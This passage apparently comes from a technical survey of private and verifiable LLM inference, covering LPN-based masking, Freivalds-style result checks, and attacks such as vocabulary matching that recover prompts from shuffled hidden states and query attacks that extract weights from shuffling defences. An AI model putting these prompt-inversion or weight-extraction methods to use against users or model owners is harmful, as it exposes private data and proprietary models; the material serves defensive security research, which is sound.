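2·(4, 3) + 3·(0, 2) = (8, 12), or (1, 5).

The client gains nothing at this size. But for vectors of 4,096 numbers, the code that Merbaum and colleagues tested has 32,768 columns and e has only 157 nonzero entries, so the client combines 157 columns of P instead of all 4,096 columns of M. On one processor core, masking the input, checking the host's answer and removing the mask took 1.56 milliseconds, compared with 8.24 milliseconds for doing the multiplication locally. With 1,024 rows and columns, outsourcing took the client more work than the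 multiplication itself, but with 16,384 it took 18.6 times less.

Preparing the public matrices is slow. For the largest size, it took 273 seconds, about as long as 2,000 ordinary products. But the matrices contain no secrets, so the host or anyone else can prepare them once and publish them for all users of the model. A client that distrusts the publisher can check them with roughly as much computation as preparing them again.

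### What the proof says

The proof uses the game described earlier. If the client replaced Ge with a uniformly random mask, the attacker would face a one-time pad and could only guess. An attacker that did better against the real mask could therefore distinguish Ge from random numbers, which the LPN assumption rules out. This argument works for any inputs, including embeddings from a public table, so it covers a host that tests guesses on its own copy of the model.

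Reuse also adds little risk, because the client draws a new e for every product. Merbaum and colleagues note that an attacker who sees q masked inputs has at most q times the advantage it has with one. Suppose the advantage is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for one input. A 200-token answer from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, needs about 51,000 products, so the advantage after the whole answer is at most about 2⁻⁸⁴. By comparison, SpliTEE formally guarantees almost no protection after a single pass through a smaller model.

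A proof without any hardness assumption is also possible, but it guarantees less protection. In *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication*, Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson (2026) studied masks of the form UV, where U has only r columns and V only r rows. The client hides a whole matrix of data, such as a batch of hidden states, and removes the mask with little computation because r is small. If the data is a uniformly random matrix of zeros and ones and r is 10, even a host with unlimited computing power guesses a given entry correctly less than 50.05% of the time.

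Real hidden states are far from uniformly random, and these masks fail the game. Each mask has rank at most r, so its rows are all combinations of r vectors. An attacker can therefore choose two inputs whose difference has rank above 2r and subtract each from the masked input it receives. Only the input that was masked leaves a remainder of rank r or less. Cohen and colleagues also prove that when r is small compared with the size of the matrix, no mask of this kind can give useful differential privacy, a standard that limits how much changing one entry can affect what the host sees. Adding noise can fix this, but the proof then needs a hardness assumption again.

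### Hiding the weights too

So far the host has known M. To hide M as well, Braverman and Newman use a "trapdoored matrix", which looks random but which its maker can quickly multiply by any vector. For example, many LPN masks placed side by side form a matrix T = LR + S, where R has few rows and S is mostly zeros. The maker can then compute Tv as L(Rv) + Sv.

The client uploads M + T once. For each input x it draws a new mask v and sends x + v, and the host returns

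(M + T)(x + v) = Mx + Mv + T(x + v).

The client computes the last two terms with its shortcuts and subtracts them. This resembles the Beaver triples of secure multi-party computation, except that a single host does nearly all the work. For a square matrix with n rows, ordinary multiplication takes about n² steps. Under the usual LPN assumption, the client needs on the order of n^(1+ε) steps, for some ε below 1, and the host's extra work is a small fraction of the original job. A stronger LPN assumption allows a smaller ε. Maverick has a similar extension for private matrices, but every client must then prepare its own tables, which is worthwhile only if the client sends many prompts.

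### From one product to a whole model

Maverick's client outsources every multiplication by a weight matrix to the host and computes everything else itself, including normalisation, SiLU and attention. It needs no polynomial approximations of these functions, so it avoids the problems CKKS has with values outside the expected range. The KV cache also stays with the client, and the host never sees the attention scores that revealed prompts in STIP.

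The masks need whole numbers, but a model uses decimals, so Maverick rounds each weight to one of 255 levels and works modulo a prime of about two billion. It rounds each input coarsely enough that no sum can exceed the modulus. After every product, the client converts the result back to decimals and rounds again so that the numbers don't grow from layer to layer. In tests by Merbaum and colleagues, this rounding changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by at most 0.04% for two Qwen models and 0.2% for Llama 4, a model with 400 billion parameters.

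MOSAIC, by James Hsin-yu Chiang and colleagues (2026), is designed for a data centre where one trusted GPU passes work to several untrusted ones. It also hides the model's weights from the untrusted GPUs. Its masks combine low-rank factors with noise, and its security depends on both LPN and learning with errors. The noise makes its results approximate, with a small chance of a larger error. MOSAIC does not check whether the untrusted GPUs computed correctly.

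Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026), in *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, use two hosts, which may both be malicious but must not collude. The client can check the answer with information that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. The hosts do only as much work as the original model requires, and the protocol runs about 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA. A client needs 179 megabytes of storage to use the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose weights take up 140 gigabytes. According to Merbaum and colleagues, the check also depends on a setup party that must not collude with the host doing the computation.

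The table compares these designs. The entry for Braverman and Newman refers to their scheme for a private matrix.

| | Hosts | Privacy depends on | Weights hidden from host | Wrong results detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | One | A TEE and one-time masks | No | Yes |
| Braverman and Newman | One | LPN | Yes | With added test inputs |
| Maverick | One | LPN | Only in an extension | Yes |
| MOSAIC | One group of GPUs | LPN, learning with errors and a trusted GPU | Yes | No |
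| Gupta and colleagues | Two | The hosts not colluding | No | Yes |

A hospital that won't rely on a promise between two companies would prefer one of the single-host designs. But Maverick's client must store large tables such as P, which Merbaum and colleagues call a key bottleneck. MOSAIC and the two-host protocol both largely avoid this problem. With the code described above, P has eight times as many entries as M. If the same code were used throughout a 72-billion-parameter model, with four bytes per entry, the tables would take up about 2.3 terabytes.

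### Speed with 72 billion parameters

Merbaum and colleagues tested Maverick and MOSAIC on Qwen2.5-72B, using Nvidia H200 GPUs in one machine. The ranges cover contexts of roughly 1,000 to 7,000 tokens.

| | Maverick | MOSAIC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted GPUs | 1 | 3 |
| Prompt tokens processed per second | 645–1,010 | 211–261 |
| Tokens generated per second | 18.4–21.6 | 1.83–1.84 |
| Trusted GPU's time per generated token | 19–27 ms | 43 ms |
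| Untrusted GPUs' time per generated token | 22 ms | 479 ms |

Maverick's figures exclude the time its trusted GPU spent preparing masks in advance, while MOSAIC's include mask preparation. But MOSAIC takes about 540 milliseconds to generate a token and Maverick about 50, so Maverick would still be faster unless preparing the masks for one token took around half a second. MOSAIC also does a harder job. Its masked weights take up 290 gigabytes, about four bytes each, because numbers that look random cannot be rounded to eight bits as ordinary weights can.

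Around 20 tokens per second is fast enough for a conversation. Cachemir, which computes on CKKS ciphertexts, needs nearly 100 seconds per token for a model one-ninth the size. On these figures, provably secure inference is now almost as fast as ordinary inference.

However, the comparison favors the masks in one way, because Cachemir's client only encrypts and decrypts, whereas Maverick's client in this test was an H200. The host's share of the work also fitted on one H200, so someone who owned the client's card could probably have run the model on it without outsourcing. The host did 22 milliseconds of work per token and left the trusted GPU with 19 to 27. Outsourcing therefore removed at most about half of the trusted GPU's work, and less once the masks are counted. The benefit should be greater for models too large to fit on the trusted hardware.

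If the trusted GPU belongs to the host and runs in a TEE, the weaknesses of TEEs remain, and the LPN proof covers only the data that leaves the TEE. This is still an improvement over GELO and SpliTEE, which disguise that data without a comparable proof.

### Catching wrong results

A mask does not stop the host from returning a wrong product. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check a matrix product. The client draws a secret random vector c and computes cM, the sum of the rows of M weighted by the entries of c. If the host's answer y equals Mx, then c·y must equal (cM)·x.

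In the example, let c be (2, 5). Then cM is 2·(1, 2) + 5·(3, 4) = (17, 24), which is (3, 3) modulo 7. The client sent (1, 0), so the correct value is 3·1 + 3·0 = 3. The host's answer of (1, 3) gives 2·1 + 5·3 = 17, which is also 3 modulo 7, so it passes. If the host had returned (1, 4), the client would have got 22, which is 1 modulo 7, and rejected it. A wrong answer passes for one in seven choices of c, or one in two billion with Maverick's modulus.

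Computing cM takes as long as the job itself, which is the same problem the mask raised. Slalom computes cM beforehand and keeps c secret so that later checks can reuse it. A host can learn a little about c by returning slightly wrong answers and seeing which ones the client accepts, so the client eventually has to replace c.

If the client checked only a few of the answer's 4,096 entries to save work, it would probably miss a change to a single entry. Maverick therefore checks the answer in coded form, where a single error affects many entries. A toy code, working modulo 7, turns y = (y₁, y₂) into four numbers: y₁, y₂, y₁ + y₂ and y₁ + 2y₂. The correct answer, (1, 3), becomes (1, 3, 4, 0), and a wrong answer, (1, 4), becomes (1, 4, 5, 2). These differ in three places, so checking one place at random catches the error with probability 3/4. The coded form of any other wrong answer also differs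 from the correct one in at least three places.

The client computes what a coded entry should be from a table Q, which holds the same combinations of the rows of M. The third row of Q is (1, 2) + (3, 4) = (4, 6), and its product with the input (1, 0) is 4, the correct coded entry. The real code makes any error show up in at least half of the coded entries. Merbaum and colleagues combine 31 random entries into each check and repeat the check with new choices, so a cheating host has less than one chance in a trillion of passing.

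This guarantee requires no hardness assumption, unlike the secrecy of the masks, and holds even against a host with unlimited computing power. The check uses only the masked input and the host's answer, so a malicious host learns nothing about the prompt when the client reports a failed check.

### Checking without hiding

Maverick has a mode without masks for users who only want to know that the provider ran the model it advertised. The host sees the prompt, runs the whole model and streams the result of every matrix product to the client. The client repeats the nonlinear steps and checks the products. The whole request takes one round trip, so the host can be far away.

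Merbaum and colleagues tested this mode over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, using a laptop without a separate GPU and a desktop with a 16-gigabyte GPU. Running Qwen3-32B locally, the laptop took close to an hour to generate 128 tokens and the desktop about ten minutes. With Maverick, the laptop generated 8 verified tokens per second and the desktop 18. Neither machine could run Llama 4 locally, but with Maverick the laptop generated 7 to 15 tokens per second and the desktop 24 to 33. The network was the main limit, since the laptop had to receive 13.8 megabytes for each Qwen3-32B token. On a home connection a tenth as fast, the data for each token would take more than a second to arrive.

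The usual alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the host show that a result is correct without revealing anything else. FlashProve, Anthropic's system, takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token from Llama 4 after a 1,024-token prompt, and about 21 seconds to verify the proof. Maverick's laptop could receive and check at least 400 tokens in the time FlashProve takes to prove one. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole answers from much smaller models, at 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and takes only 1 to 3.7 seconds to verify them. It reached 1,855 tokens per minute when the work was spread over many machines.

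Zero-knowledge proofs remain useful when the provider wants to keep its weights secret. Maverick's client receives enough inputs and outputs of each weight matrix to recover the matrix by solving linear equations. This doesn't matter for an open-weight model, but it would expose the weights of a closed one.

### Verification from privacy

A client that already hides its data can use that hiding to catch a cheating host. Braverman and Newman suggest mixing vectors of zeros with the real inputs. The client knows that the products of these vectors must be zero, and the host cannot tell these vectors from the real inputs.

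Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, apply the same idea to a whole model:

1. A trusted party runs the model on many short sequences of random tokens and publishes the resulting scores.
2. The client picks one sequence, say of three tokens, and inserts the tokens at random places in its prompt. It sets the attention so that they and the real tokens ignore each other.
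3. The host runs the model on the hidden prompt and returns the scores for every position.
4. The client compares the scores at the three test positions with the published ones.

The extra tokens add 3% to the work for a 100-token prompt and leave the answer unchanged. The host has only about a 1 in 177,000 chance of guessing their positions. To test whether the scores identify a model, Pal and colleagues added up the differences between two sets of scores. Honest runs with different batch sizes differed by at most 10.9 in total. Rounding the weights to eight bits changed the scores by at least 3,499, and even one step of further training changed them by at least 471. Their second protocol, which runs on top of secure multi-party computation, was about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method for one pass through a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

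This evidence is weaker than that from Maverick's check. Pal and colleagues tested 50,000 sequences per model and several ways of cheating, but nobody has proved that a cheaper model cannot imitate the scores. They also acknowledge that if the host leaves one random token out of a 100-token prompt, all three test tokens remain 97% of the time and the host passes. Omitting a token saves the host almost no money, but it might help a host that wants to cause harm, because the missing token could be the "no" in "no fever".

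The method also needs a privacy protection that makes all inputs look alike to the host. If the host can pick out the test tokens, it can compute those correctly and make up the results for the rest.

### What still stands in the way

In the private mode, the client must unmask each result before it can prepare the next input, so every product takes a round trip. Merbaum and colleagues cut the round trips per token for Qwen3-32B from 449 to 257 by combining products that share an input. If each round trip takes 10 milliseconds, each token still takes at least 2.6 seconds, and a 200-token summary takes nearly nine minutes. A hospital could accept this for summaries prepared overnight, but the delay rules out conversation unless the client's machine is in or near the data centre. Faster chips will not help, because the delay comes mostly from distance and network equipment.

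The client also has to stay connected throughout and do the nonlinear steps for every token. The laptop tests suggest this much is manageable, since the laptop repeated the same steps for a 400-billion-parameter model. But long prompts slowed it down, and in the private mode it would also have to make and remove the masks.

Most of these designs assume that the client may see the weights. Huang and colleagues avoid this assumption in Talaria, but only by using masks that leave half of the dimensions uncovered. Customers of a closed model therefore gain little from the new protocols.

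Finally, the proofs depend on LPN being hard for the parameters the designer chooses. If the noise is too sparse, an attacker can pick a set of equations that happen to be free of noise and solve them for the secret. Braverman and Newman warn that security does not decline gradually as designers reduce the parameters.

Maverick's figure of 157 nonzero entries comes from a formula that its designers call a heuristic. The formula is meant to guard against linear tests, in which the host multiplies the mask by a fixed vector and looks for results that come up too often. If every combination of the rows of G has at least a share δ of nonzero entries, and e has t nonzero entries, the bias is at most exp(−δt). With δ = 1/2 and t = 157, this bound is about 2⁻¹¹³. According to earlier work that Merbaum and colleagues cite, all known practical attacks on suitable codes amount to linear tests, including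 a family of decoding methods that began in 1962.

Some codes withstand linear tests but are still unsafe. Reed–Solomon codes spread errors as widely as any code can, but their algebraic structure lets a fast algorithm find the sparse vector. Maverick uses repeat-accumulate-accumulate codes, which copy each number several times and then shuffle, rescale and add up the results twice. Nobody knows a fast way to decode them, and cryptographers conjecture that none exists. But rigorous results on how well they spread errors over large prime fields appeared only in 2026, so this version of LPN has had much less scrutiny than the general problem.

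A cautious client can widen the security margin by doubling the number of nonzero entries. This would square the bound on the bias, to about 2⁻²²⁶, and roughly double the work of removing each mask. It would not help if someone found a fast decoding method for the code itself. The designers would then have to choose another code and recompute the public tables.

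## Does a large number of possible permutations protect the prompt?

STIP, PermLLM and Centaur shuffle a model's internal values, and their papers defend this by counting the orderings a host would have to try. A vector of 4,096 numbers has 4,096! orderings, far too many to guess. Ritual's *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* adds that permutations also looked safe because searching a large set of separate options is often much harder than adjusting a continuous quantity.

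This count is correct, but a large number of keys does not make a cipher secure. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, yet readers of newspaper puzzles solve such ciphers by hand. Instead of searching through the keys, they use the frequencies and patterns of the letters, which the substitution preserves. Similarly, a host can try to read a shuffled prompt by looking for something that the shuffle preserves.

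### Guessing tokens instead of permutations

Thomas and colleagues found such a method in 2025. It is easiest to follow without any shuffling. Suppose the host has the hidden states of a prompt at some layer of an open-weight model and wants to recover the tokens. In most current language models, each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the host can recover the prompt from left to right:

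1. It runs every token in the vocabulary through its own copy of the model, as a one-token prompt, and keeps the token whose hidden state matches the first one it observed.
2. It places every token in the vocabulary after the recovered one, runs these two-token prompts, and keeps the token that reproduces the second hidden state.
3. It continues in this way to the end of the prompt.

The attack lets the host check its guesses one token at a time. Llama-3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so recovering a 50-token prompt takes at most 50 × 128,256 trials, or about 6.4 million. If the host could check only complete prompts, it would face 128,256⁵⁰ possibilities, or about 10²⁵⁵.

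This attack is usually called vocabulary matching, as is the attack on AloePri described earlier. It compares hidden states, whereas the AloePri attack compares disguised weights with public ones.

The match is rarely exact, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The host therefore adds up the absolute differences between the two vectors and accepts a token if the total is below a threshold. If no token qualifies, it takes the closest one. Thomas and colleagues set the thresholds using 50 other prompts, which a real host could also do in advance.

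Two changes reduced the time for the basic attack on a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes. Trying possible next tokens in order of likelihood, as ranked by a language model, cut the average number of trials per token from half the vocabulary to about 100. Storing the keys and values of the tokens already recovered made the attack another 20 times faster on average.

### Sorting removes the shuffle

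Suppose the host now sees each hidden state with its coordinates in an unknown order. For example, a vocabulary of three tokens might have the following hidden states at some layer.

| Token | Hidden state | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| fever | (2, −1, 5, 0) | (−1, 0, 2, 5) |
| cough | (3, 3, −2, 1) | (−2, 1, 3, 3) |
| rash | (0, 4, 1, −3) | (−3, 0, 1, 4) |

The host observes (5.1, 0, 1.9, −1) and sorts the values into (−1, 0, 1.9, 5.1). These differ from the sorted state for "fever" by a total of 0.2, compared with 5.2 for "cough" and 4.0 for "rash". The host therefore identifies the token as "fever" after three trials, without considering any of the 24 orderings. It can then recover the permutation, because it knows where each value started and ended up.

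Using a different permutation for each token does not help, since all orderings of the same numbers give the same sorted list. A scheme can also shuffle the order of the hidden states, so that the host doesn't know which state belongs to the first token. The host then compares each candidate with all the states it has not yet matched. Only one state depends on the first token alone, and after the host has found it, only one of the remaining states depends on just the first two tokens. This dependence lets the host recover the order of the prompt.

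Thomas and colleagues tested the attack on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,000 web texts published after the models' training data ended. They cut the texts to at most 50 tokens and attacked six layers, from the 1st to the 26th. The strongest shuffle reordered the coordinates of every hidden state separately and then reordered the states. The attack still recovered 99.0 to 99.9% of prompts perfectly from Gemma and 97.6 to 98.9% from Llama. Most of the other prompts were partly readable. In the basic attack, the few errors came mainly from line breaks, hyphens and accidental repetitions such as "the price price", where the host accepted a wrong token too early because of the likelihood ranking. In smaller tests without shuffling, the attack worked equally well on prompts of more than 200 tokens.

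These results make sense if we count bits instead of permutations. Identifying one token out of 128,256 takes only 17 bits, and a sorted list of thousands of numbers contains far more. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that different prompts have different hidden states, but their proof does not cover sorted states. Two prompts could in principle have the same sorted states, though the experiments suggest that this almost never happens. Deeper layers offer little extra protection. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports that token identity persists through all 32 layers of the model it examines.

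### What the host needs to know

The attack rests on four assumptions:

- The host can reproduce the client's computation closely enough for the threshold to work.
- Different candidates rarely give the same hidden state, or the same sorted state if the scheme shuffles coordinates.
- Each token attends only to earlier tokens. BERT does not meet this condition, because its tokens also attend to later ones.
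- The host has the model's weights.

The last assumption protects STIP and Centaur less than it might seem to. Both are meant for private models, but the host has to run the model, so it holds all the shuffled weights except the embedding table. If it feeds a correctly shuffled embedding into these weights, it gets correctly shuffled hidden states, which it can compare with the ones it observed, so it lacks only the list of possible embeddings to try.

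Thomas and colleagues suggest two ways to get that list. Many models use the same numbers for the embedding table and the final matrix that produces the scores, and the host already has a shuffled copy of that matrix. STIP also reorders the scores, so the host may still have to work out which word each row stands for, as in a substitution cipher. If the two matrices differ, the host can build its own table from the embeddings that users send over many requests. Both methods take more work than attacking an open-weight model, and the published success rates are for open-weight models.

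The attack does not yet work against a shuffle that mixes the numbers of all tokens together, because the host cannot tell which values belong to the same hidden state. But a scheme can use this shuffle only for functions such as SiLU that act on each number separately. Softmax and normalisation need all the values for one token to stay together. PermLLM uses the full shuffle for SiLU-like functions and the weaker one for softmax and normalisation, but only the user sees the shuffled values.

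### What distance correlation leaves out

The designers of STIP and Centaur also cited a theorem. It concerns distance correlation, which is high when vectors that are far apart in one set correspond to vectors that are far apart in another. Fei Zheng and colleagues proved in 2022 that, on average over random matrices A, random weights w and permutations π,

distance correlation of x and xAπ ≤ distance correlation of x and x·w.

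On the left, a random matrix transforms the vector x and a permutation shuffles the result. On the right, random weights reduce x to a single number. The designers concluded that a shuffled hidden state reveals less about the input than one number does, and that nobody could rebuild thousands of coordinates from one number.

Thomas and colleagues point out that one number, a weighted sum of a hidden state's coordinates, may be enough to identify a token, because the host only needs to choose from a known list rather than rebuild an arbitrary vector. With the weights (1, 2, 1, 1), the hidden states for "fever", "cough" and "rash" in the table become 5, 8 and 6, so a host that sees a 5 knows the token is "fever". They also proved that random weights tend to keep the sums of different vectors apart. For two vectors of 4,096 coordinates, the sums differ by at least 1/64 of the total coordinate-by-coordinate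 difference with probability at least 32%. They have not tested whether the whole attack works with such sums, where rounding errors would matter more.

Distance correlation is also a poor measure of whether someone can recover the data. If every word in a dictionary were given a random serial number, words with similar meanings would get unrelated numbers, so the distance correlation would be close to zero, but anyone with the list could decode every word. Thomas and colleagues prove more generally that, of two pairs of data and encodings, the pair with the lower distance correlation can be the one that an attacker can reconstruct.

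The theorem also considers one vector at a time, under random weights. A real model has fixed weights, and attention links each token to the earlier ones. The attack uses these links to recover the prompt one token at a time.

### What a rotation leaves unchanged

Sorting works because a permutation changes the order of the numbers but not their values. A property that stays the same under a transformation is called an invariant. If an invariant is different for each token, and the host can compute it for every token in the vocabulary, the host can identify the tokens no matter how many keys there are.

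A rotation hides embeddings better than a permutation because it changes the numbers as well as their order. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues, 2026) presents ConjFormer, a scheme in which the client multiplies its embeddings by a secret orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects them. The client transforms the weights to match, so the host computes the correct result in rotated coordinates. The scheme requires a small change to the model's normalisation step. In models trained with this change from the start, perplexity rose by 0.13 to 1.97%.

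There are infinitely many rotations, but they all preserve lengths and dot products. For example, one rotation turns (3, 4) into (5, 0) and (1, 2) into (2.2, 0.4). The lengths stay 5 and √5, and the dot product stays 11 (3·1 + 4·2 = 5·2.2 + 0·0.4). The host can still see lengths, distances between tokens, repeated tokens and attention scores.

An infinite number of keys gives the client almost no protection if the client uses the public embedding table, because the host can identify tokens by the lengths of their embeddings alone. Almost every token's embedding has a unique length, so the host can calculate all the lengths in advance and look up each one it sees. Yukhimchuk and colleagues report that this recovers nearly 100% of tokens.

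Their remedy is to fine-tune the model, including the embedding table, and keep the new table secret. The length attack failed completely on GPT-2 and Llama models that they fine-tuned on medical abstracts. They then tried to find the secret rotation by comparing the uploaded weights with the public ones. ConjFormer gives the queries and keys in each layer their own extra rotation, but this cancels when the host multiplies the query and key weight matrices together, so the host can combine evidence from all the layers. The best attack listed the right token among its top ten guesses at most 1.3% of the time, and among its top hundred at most 5.5%. Without the rotation, comparing the fine-tuned embeddings with the public table put the right token in the top ten for 17 to 39% of tokens.

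The rotation therefore protects against these attacks, but only if the client has changed the embeddings enough. The researchers trained at a high learning rate to move the weights away from the public ones. They acknowledge that a host may do better if it knows some of the text or sees one key used for a long time. The attention scores are another concern, since similar scores were enough to reconstruct prompts under STIP. Yukhimchuk and colleagues tested a simpler use of these scores, in which the host runs each token by itself and treats its scores as a fingerprint. Changing the rotation does not change the fingerprint, but further fine-tuning does.

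### Shuffles that protect the weights

Some schemes use permutations to hide the model from the client. In SAFHIRE, the server applies each weight matrix to homomorphically encrypted data, shuffles the results and returns them. The client decrypts them, applies the nonlinear function and encrypts the output for the next layer. This avoids computing nonlinear functions under encryption, but the client sees intermediate values that depend on the weights.

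Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, broke this protection by having the client send very simple inputs. Suppose the weight matrix has the rows (2, 5), (7, 1) and (4, 3). For the input (1, 0), the correct output is the first column, (2, 7, 4). The client might receive a shuffled and slightly noisy version, (7.2, 3.9, 2.1). The true values lie on a fixed grid, here the whole numbers, and the noise must be less than half a step for decryption to be correct. The client can therefore round to (7, 4, 2) and sort to get (2, 4, 7), the exact values in the column. An input of all zeros reveals the layer's constant terms in the same way.

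Recovering the sorted columns of a layer with d inputs takes d + 1 queries. Kim and Lee did this for all 21 layers of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with 5,712 queries and no errors. Drawing a new permutation for every query did not change the accuracy of the recovery, but for some layers the client then needs more queries to cover every column.

The client learns which numbers each column contains but not their positions, so it cannot rebuild the matrix with this attack alone. The sorted columns still identify the model. Kim and Lee used them to distinguish 20 separately trained copies of ResNet-20 and to trace 15 fine-tuned models back to the correct originals. They state that the attack does not apply to STIP, Centaur or PermLLM, because each fails to meet at least one of its conditions.

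SAFHIRE supports the shuffle with a differential privacy argument that the decryption noise blurs each value and the shuffle strengthens the effect. Kim and Lee found two problems with this argument. First, the guarantee is about telling apart two inputs to the same model, but a client trying to steal the weights needs to tell apart two models. Second, noise small enough for correct decryption never makes neighbouring grid values overlap, so it does not blur the values.

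Making the noise 100 times larger left the classifier's accuracy at 82.2%, but the client could still identify all 20 models. At 1,000 times, the client identified only one model, and accuracy fell to 59.0%. The client can also repeat each query and average the answers. Five repetitions reduced the average error at that noise level from 0.92 to 0.38.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, went further and recovered working weights from language models. Their attack targets protocols in which the client sees shuffled values at the nonlinear steps, as in PermLLM. The client sends the same prompt many times. Each run uses new permutations, and rounding in the secret-sharing protocol changes the values very slightly. The client might see (0.3100, 0.8500, −0.2000) in one run and (−0.2001, 0.3101, 0.8499) in another.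 It pairs up the closest numbers, which puts both runs in the same order even though it doesn't know the original order.

The tiny differences between runs then give the client enough linear equations to solve for the weights. The recovered weights have their rows and columns in the wrong order, but the orders match from layer to layer, so the copied model works. For the small models Pythia-70m and GPT-2, the client matched more than 98% of values correctly, and Li and colleagues estimate that the queries would cost less than a dollar at commercial prices. The copy of GPT-2 had a perplexity of 47.92, compared with 21.11 for the original, but at most six minutes of further training brought it down to 21.15. The recovered weights become less accurate as models grow, and the experiments do not show how well the attack would work on a model with billions of parameters.

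### Adding noise to the shuffle

Noise can also protect prompts from vocabulary matching. Thomas and colleagues tried several ways of disturbing the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B. The table shows how closely the recovered text matched the original at the most vulnerable of the six layers, measured by ROUGE-L, an overlap score from 0 to 1. "Shuffled" means the strongest shuffle. The last column gives the model's score on LiveBench, a broad test of ability, relative to the original model's score.

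| Protection | Not shuffled | Shuffled | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise of 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise of 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random vector before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

The client adds normally distributed noise, with the standard deviation shown, to the input embeddings. The LiveBench scores above 100% are within the test's normal variation.

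Shuffling combined with a little noise protected the prompt well, although neither did so alone. The combination probably works because sorting removes much of what distinguishes one hidden state from another. Two states may differ in thousands of positions but contain a similar mix of large and small numbers, so their sorted versions are close together and a little noise can make them hard to tell apart. Ten times as much noise made the model almost useless.

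This is the best argument for shuffling, since the smaller amount of noise did no measurable harm. But the evidence comes from one fairly small model, and Thomas and colleagues warn that an extension of their attack may still succeed. They designed the attack they tested for tiny rounding differences, not for deliberate noise. AloePri also combines shuffling with noise, but the attack on its weights still recovered some tokens.

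*Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* proposes adapters, small trained components that alter the hidden states before the client sends them. The adapters are meant to hide selected details, and they add 5.6 to 8.4% to the response time. In one example, an attacker could tell that the text was an airline review but could not recover the flight number, route or date. A hospital might accept this if only names and dates were sensitive, but the general subject of a patient note is often private too.

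### Splitting the prompt between hosts

The attack needs the hidden states of consecutive tokens, so another defence is to give each host only some of those states. *Cascade*, by Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, divides the prompt into short runs of tokens and assigns them in turn to several compute hosts. Most of a model's steps process each token separately, so each host can perform them on its own tokens.

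Attention combines tokens from different shares, so Cascade uses a second group of hosts for it. Each attention host receives queries from one share and keys and values from another, and computes a partial average and the sum of its exponentials. A compute host then combines the partial averages into the exact full average, weighting each by its sum. For example, if one partial average is 2 with a sum of 6, and another is 10 with a sum of 2, the full average is (6·2 + 2·10)/8 = 4. Cascade can split the shares further for this step so that no attention host sees two whole shares.

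The method is fast because it uses no cryptography. One pass through BERT-base on a 128-token prompt took 0.74 seconds with eight compute hosts, compared with 0.09 seconds without protection and 33.91 seconds with PUMA. The hosts exchanged 0.08 gigabytes of data, compared with 10.8 for PUMA.

To carry out vocabulary matching, a host must now guess all the tokens between two of its runs before it can check them. Five missing tokens from Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 have about 10²⁷ combinations, which would take more than 30 billion years to try at one per nanosecond. This argument also relies on counting combinations, and ranking tokens by likelihood weakens it. If the host needed only about 100 trials per token, as in the basic attack, five tokens would take around 10¹⁰ trials, which a determined host could manage. The gaps therefore need to be much longer. Dealing runs of eight tokens to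 eight hosts leaves 56 missing tokens between a host's runs, far too many for this search even with the ranking.

Other attacks try to fill in the missing text from context. Thomas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to do this from the hidden states that one compute host sees after the first layer. When tokens were distributed one at a time among four hosts, the reconstruction had a ROUGE-L score of 0.70. When runs of eight tokens were distributed among eight hosts, the score fell to 0.22. Reconstruction from the attention hosts' data scored 0.24 when Cascade split each share into four. They do not claim provable security for Cascade, and these scores cover only the attacks they tried.

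Longer runs of tokens make the missing text harder to guess, but they also reveal longer phrases. Each compute host starts with the embeddings of its own tokens and can identify those tokens by looking up the embeddings in the public table. With eight hosts, each can read an eighth of the prompt in pieces of eight tokens. A piece that long can contain a patient's name and diagnosis, and leaking it would hardly change an average overlap score.

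Cascade also depends on the hosts not sharing what they see. Eight compute hosts require 64 attention hosts in the basic design, for a total of 72, and 1,024 attention hosts if each share is split into four. The speed tests with eight compute hosts used 18 machines, so some machines must have played several roles. A client would have trouble finding even 72 independent companies, and each additional role it gives a company lets that company see more of the prompt.

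## How often can the same secret be reused?

The host can use vocabulary matching to read a shuffled prompt the first time it sees one. Other disguises hide a single prompt well but fail once the client has used the same secret for many prompts, or once the host has inserted some inputs of its own.

The one-time pad shows why reusing a secret can be unsafe. Suppose a hospital hides a patient's temperature of 38 degrees by adding a mask of 77 modulo 100. The host receives 15, which could stand for any number from 0 to 99. The next morning the hospital sends 41 with the same mask, and the host receives 18. The host still can't tell what either temperature is, but it can tell that the second is three degrees higher. If it learns that the first reading was 38, it can work out the mask and read everything else the hospital sent with it.

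With token embeddings, the difference alone can give away the text. If the client adds the same mask r to the embeddings x₁ and x₂, the host can compute

(x₁ + r) − (x₂ + r) = x₁ − x₂.

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 16 billion ordered pairs, few enough for a computer to search. A difference between two vectors of 4,096 numbers will almost always match only one pair.

Reusing a key is safe if each message gets enough fresh randomness. A client can keep one CKKS key for thousands of prompts because it draws new random numbers for every ciphertext, and the security proof allows for this reuse. With obfuscation, adding fresh randomness takes a lot of computation. AloePri, for example, is fast because the client transforms the weights only once and keeps the same secret, but the host can then compare months of traffic protected by that secret.

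### Counting tokens

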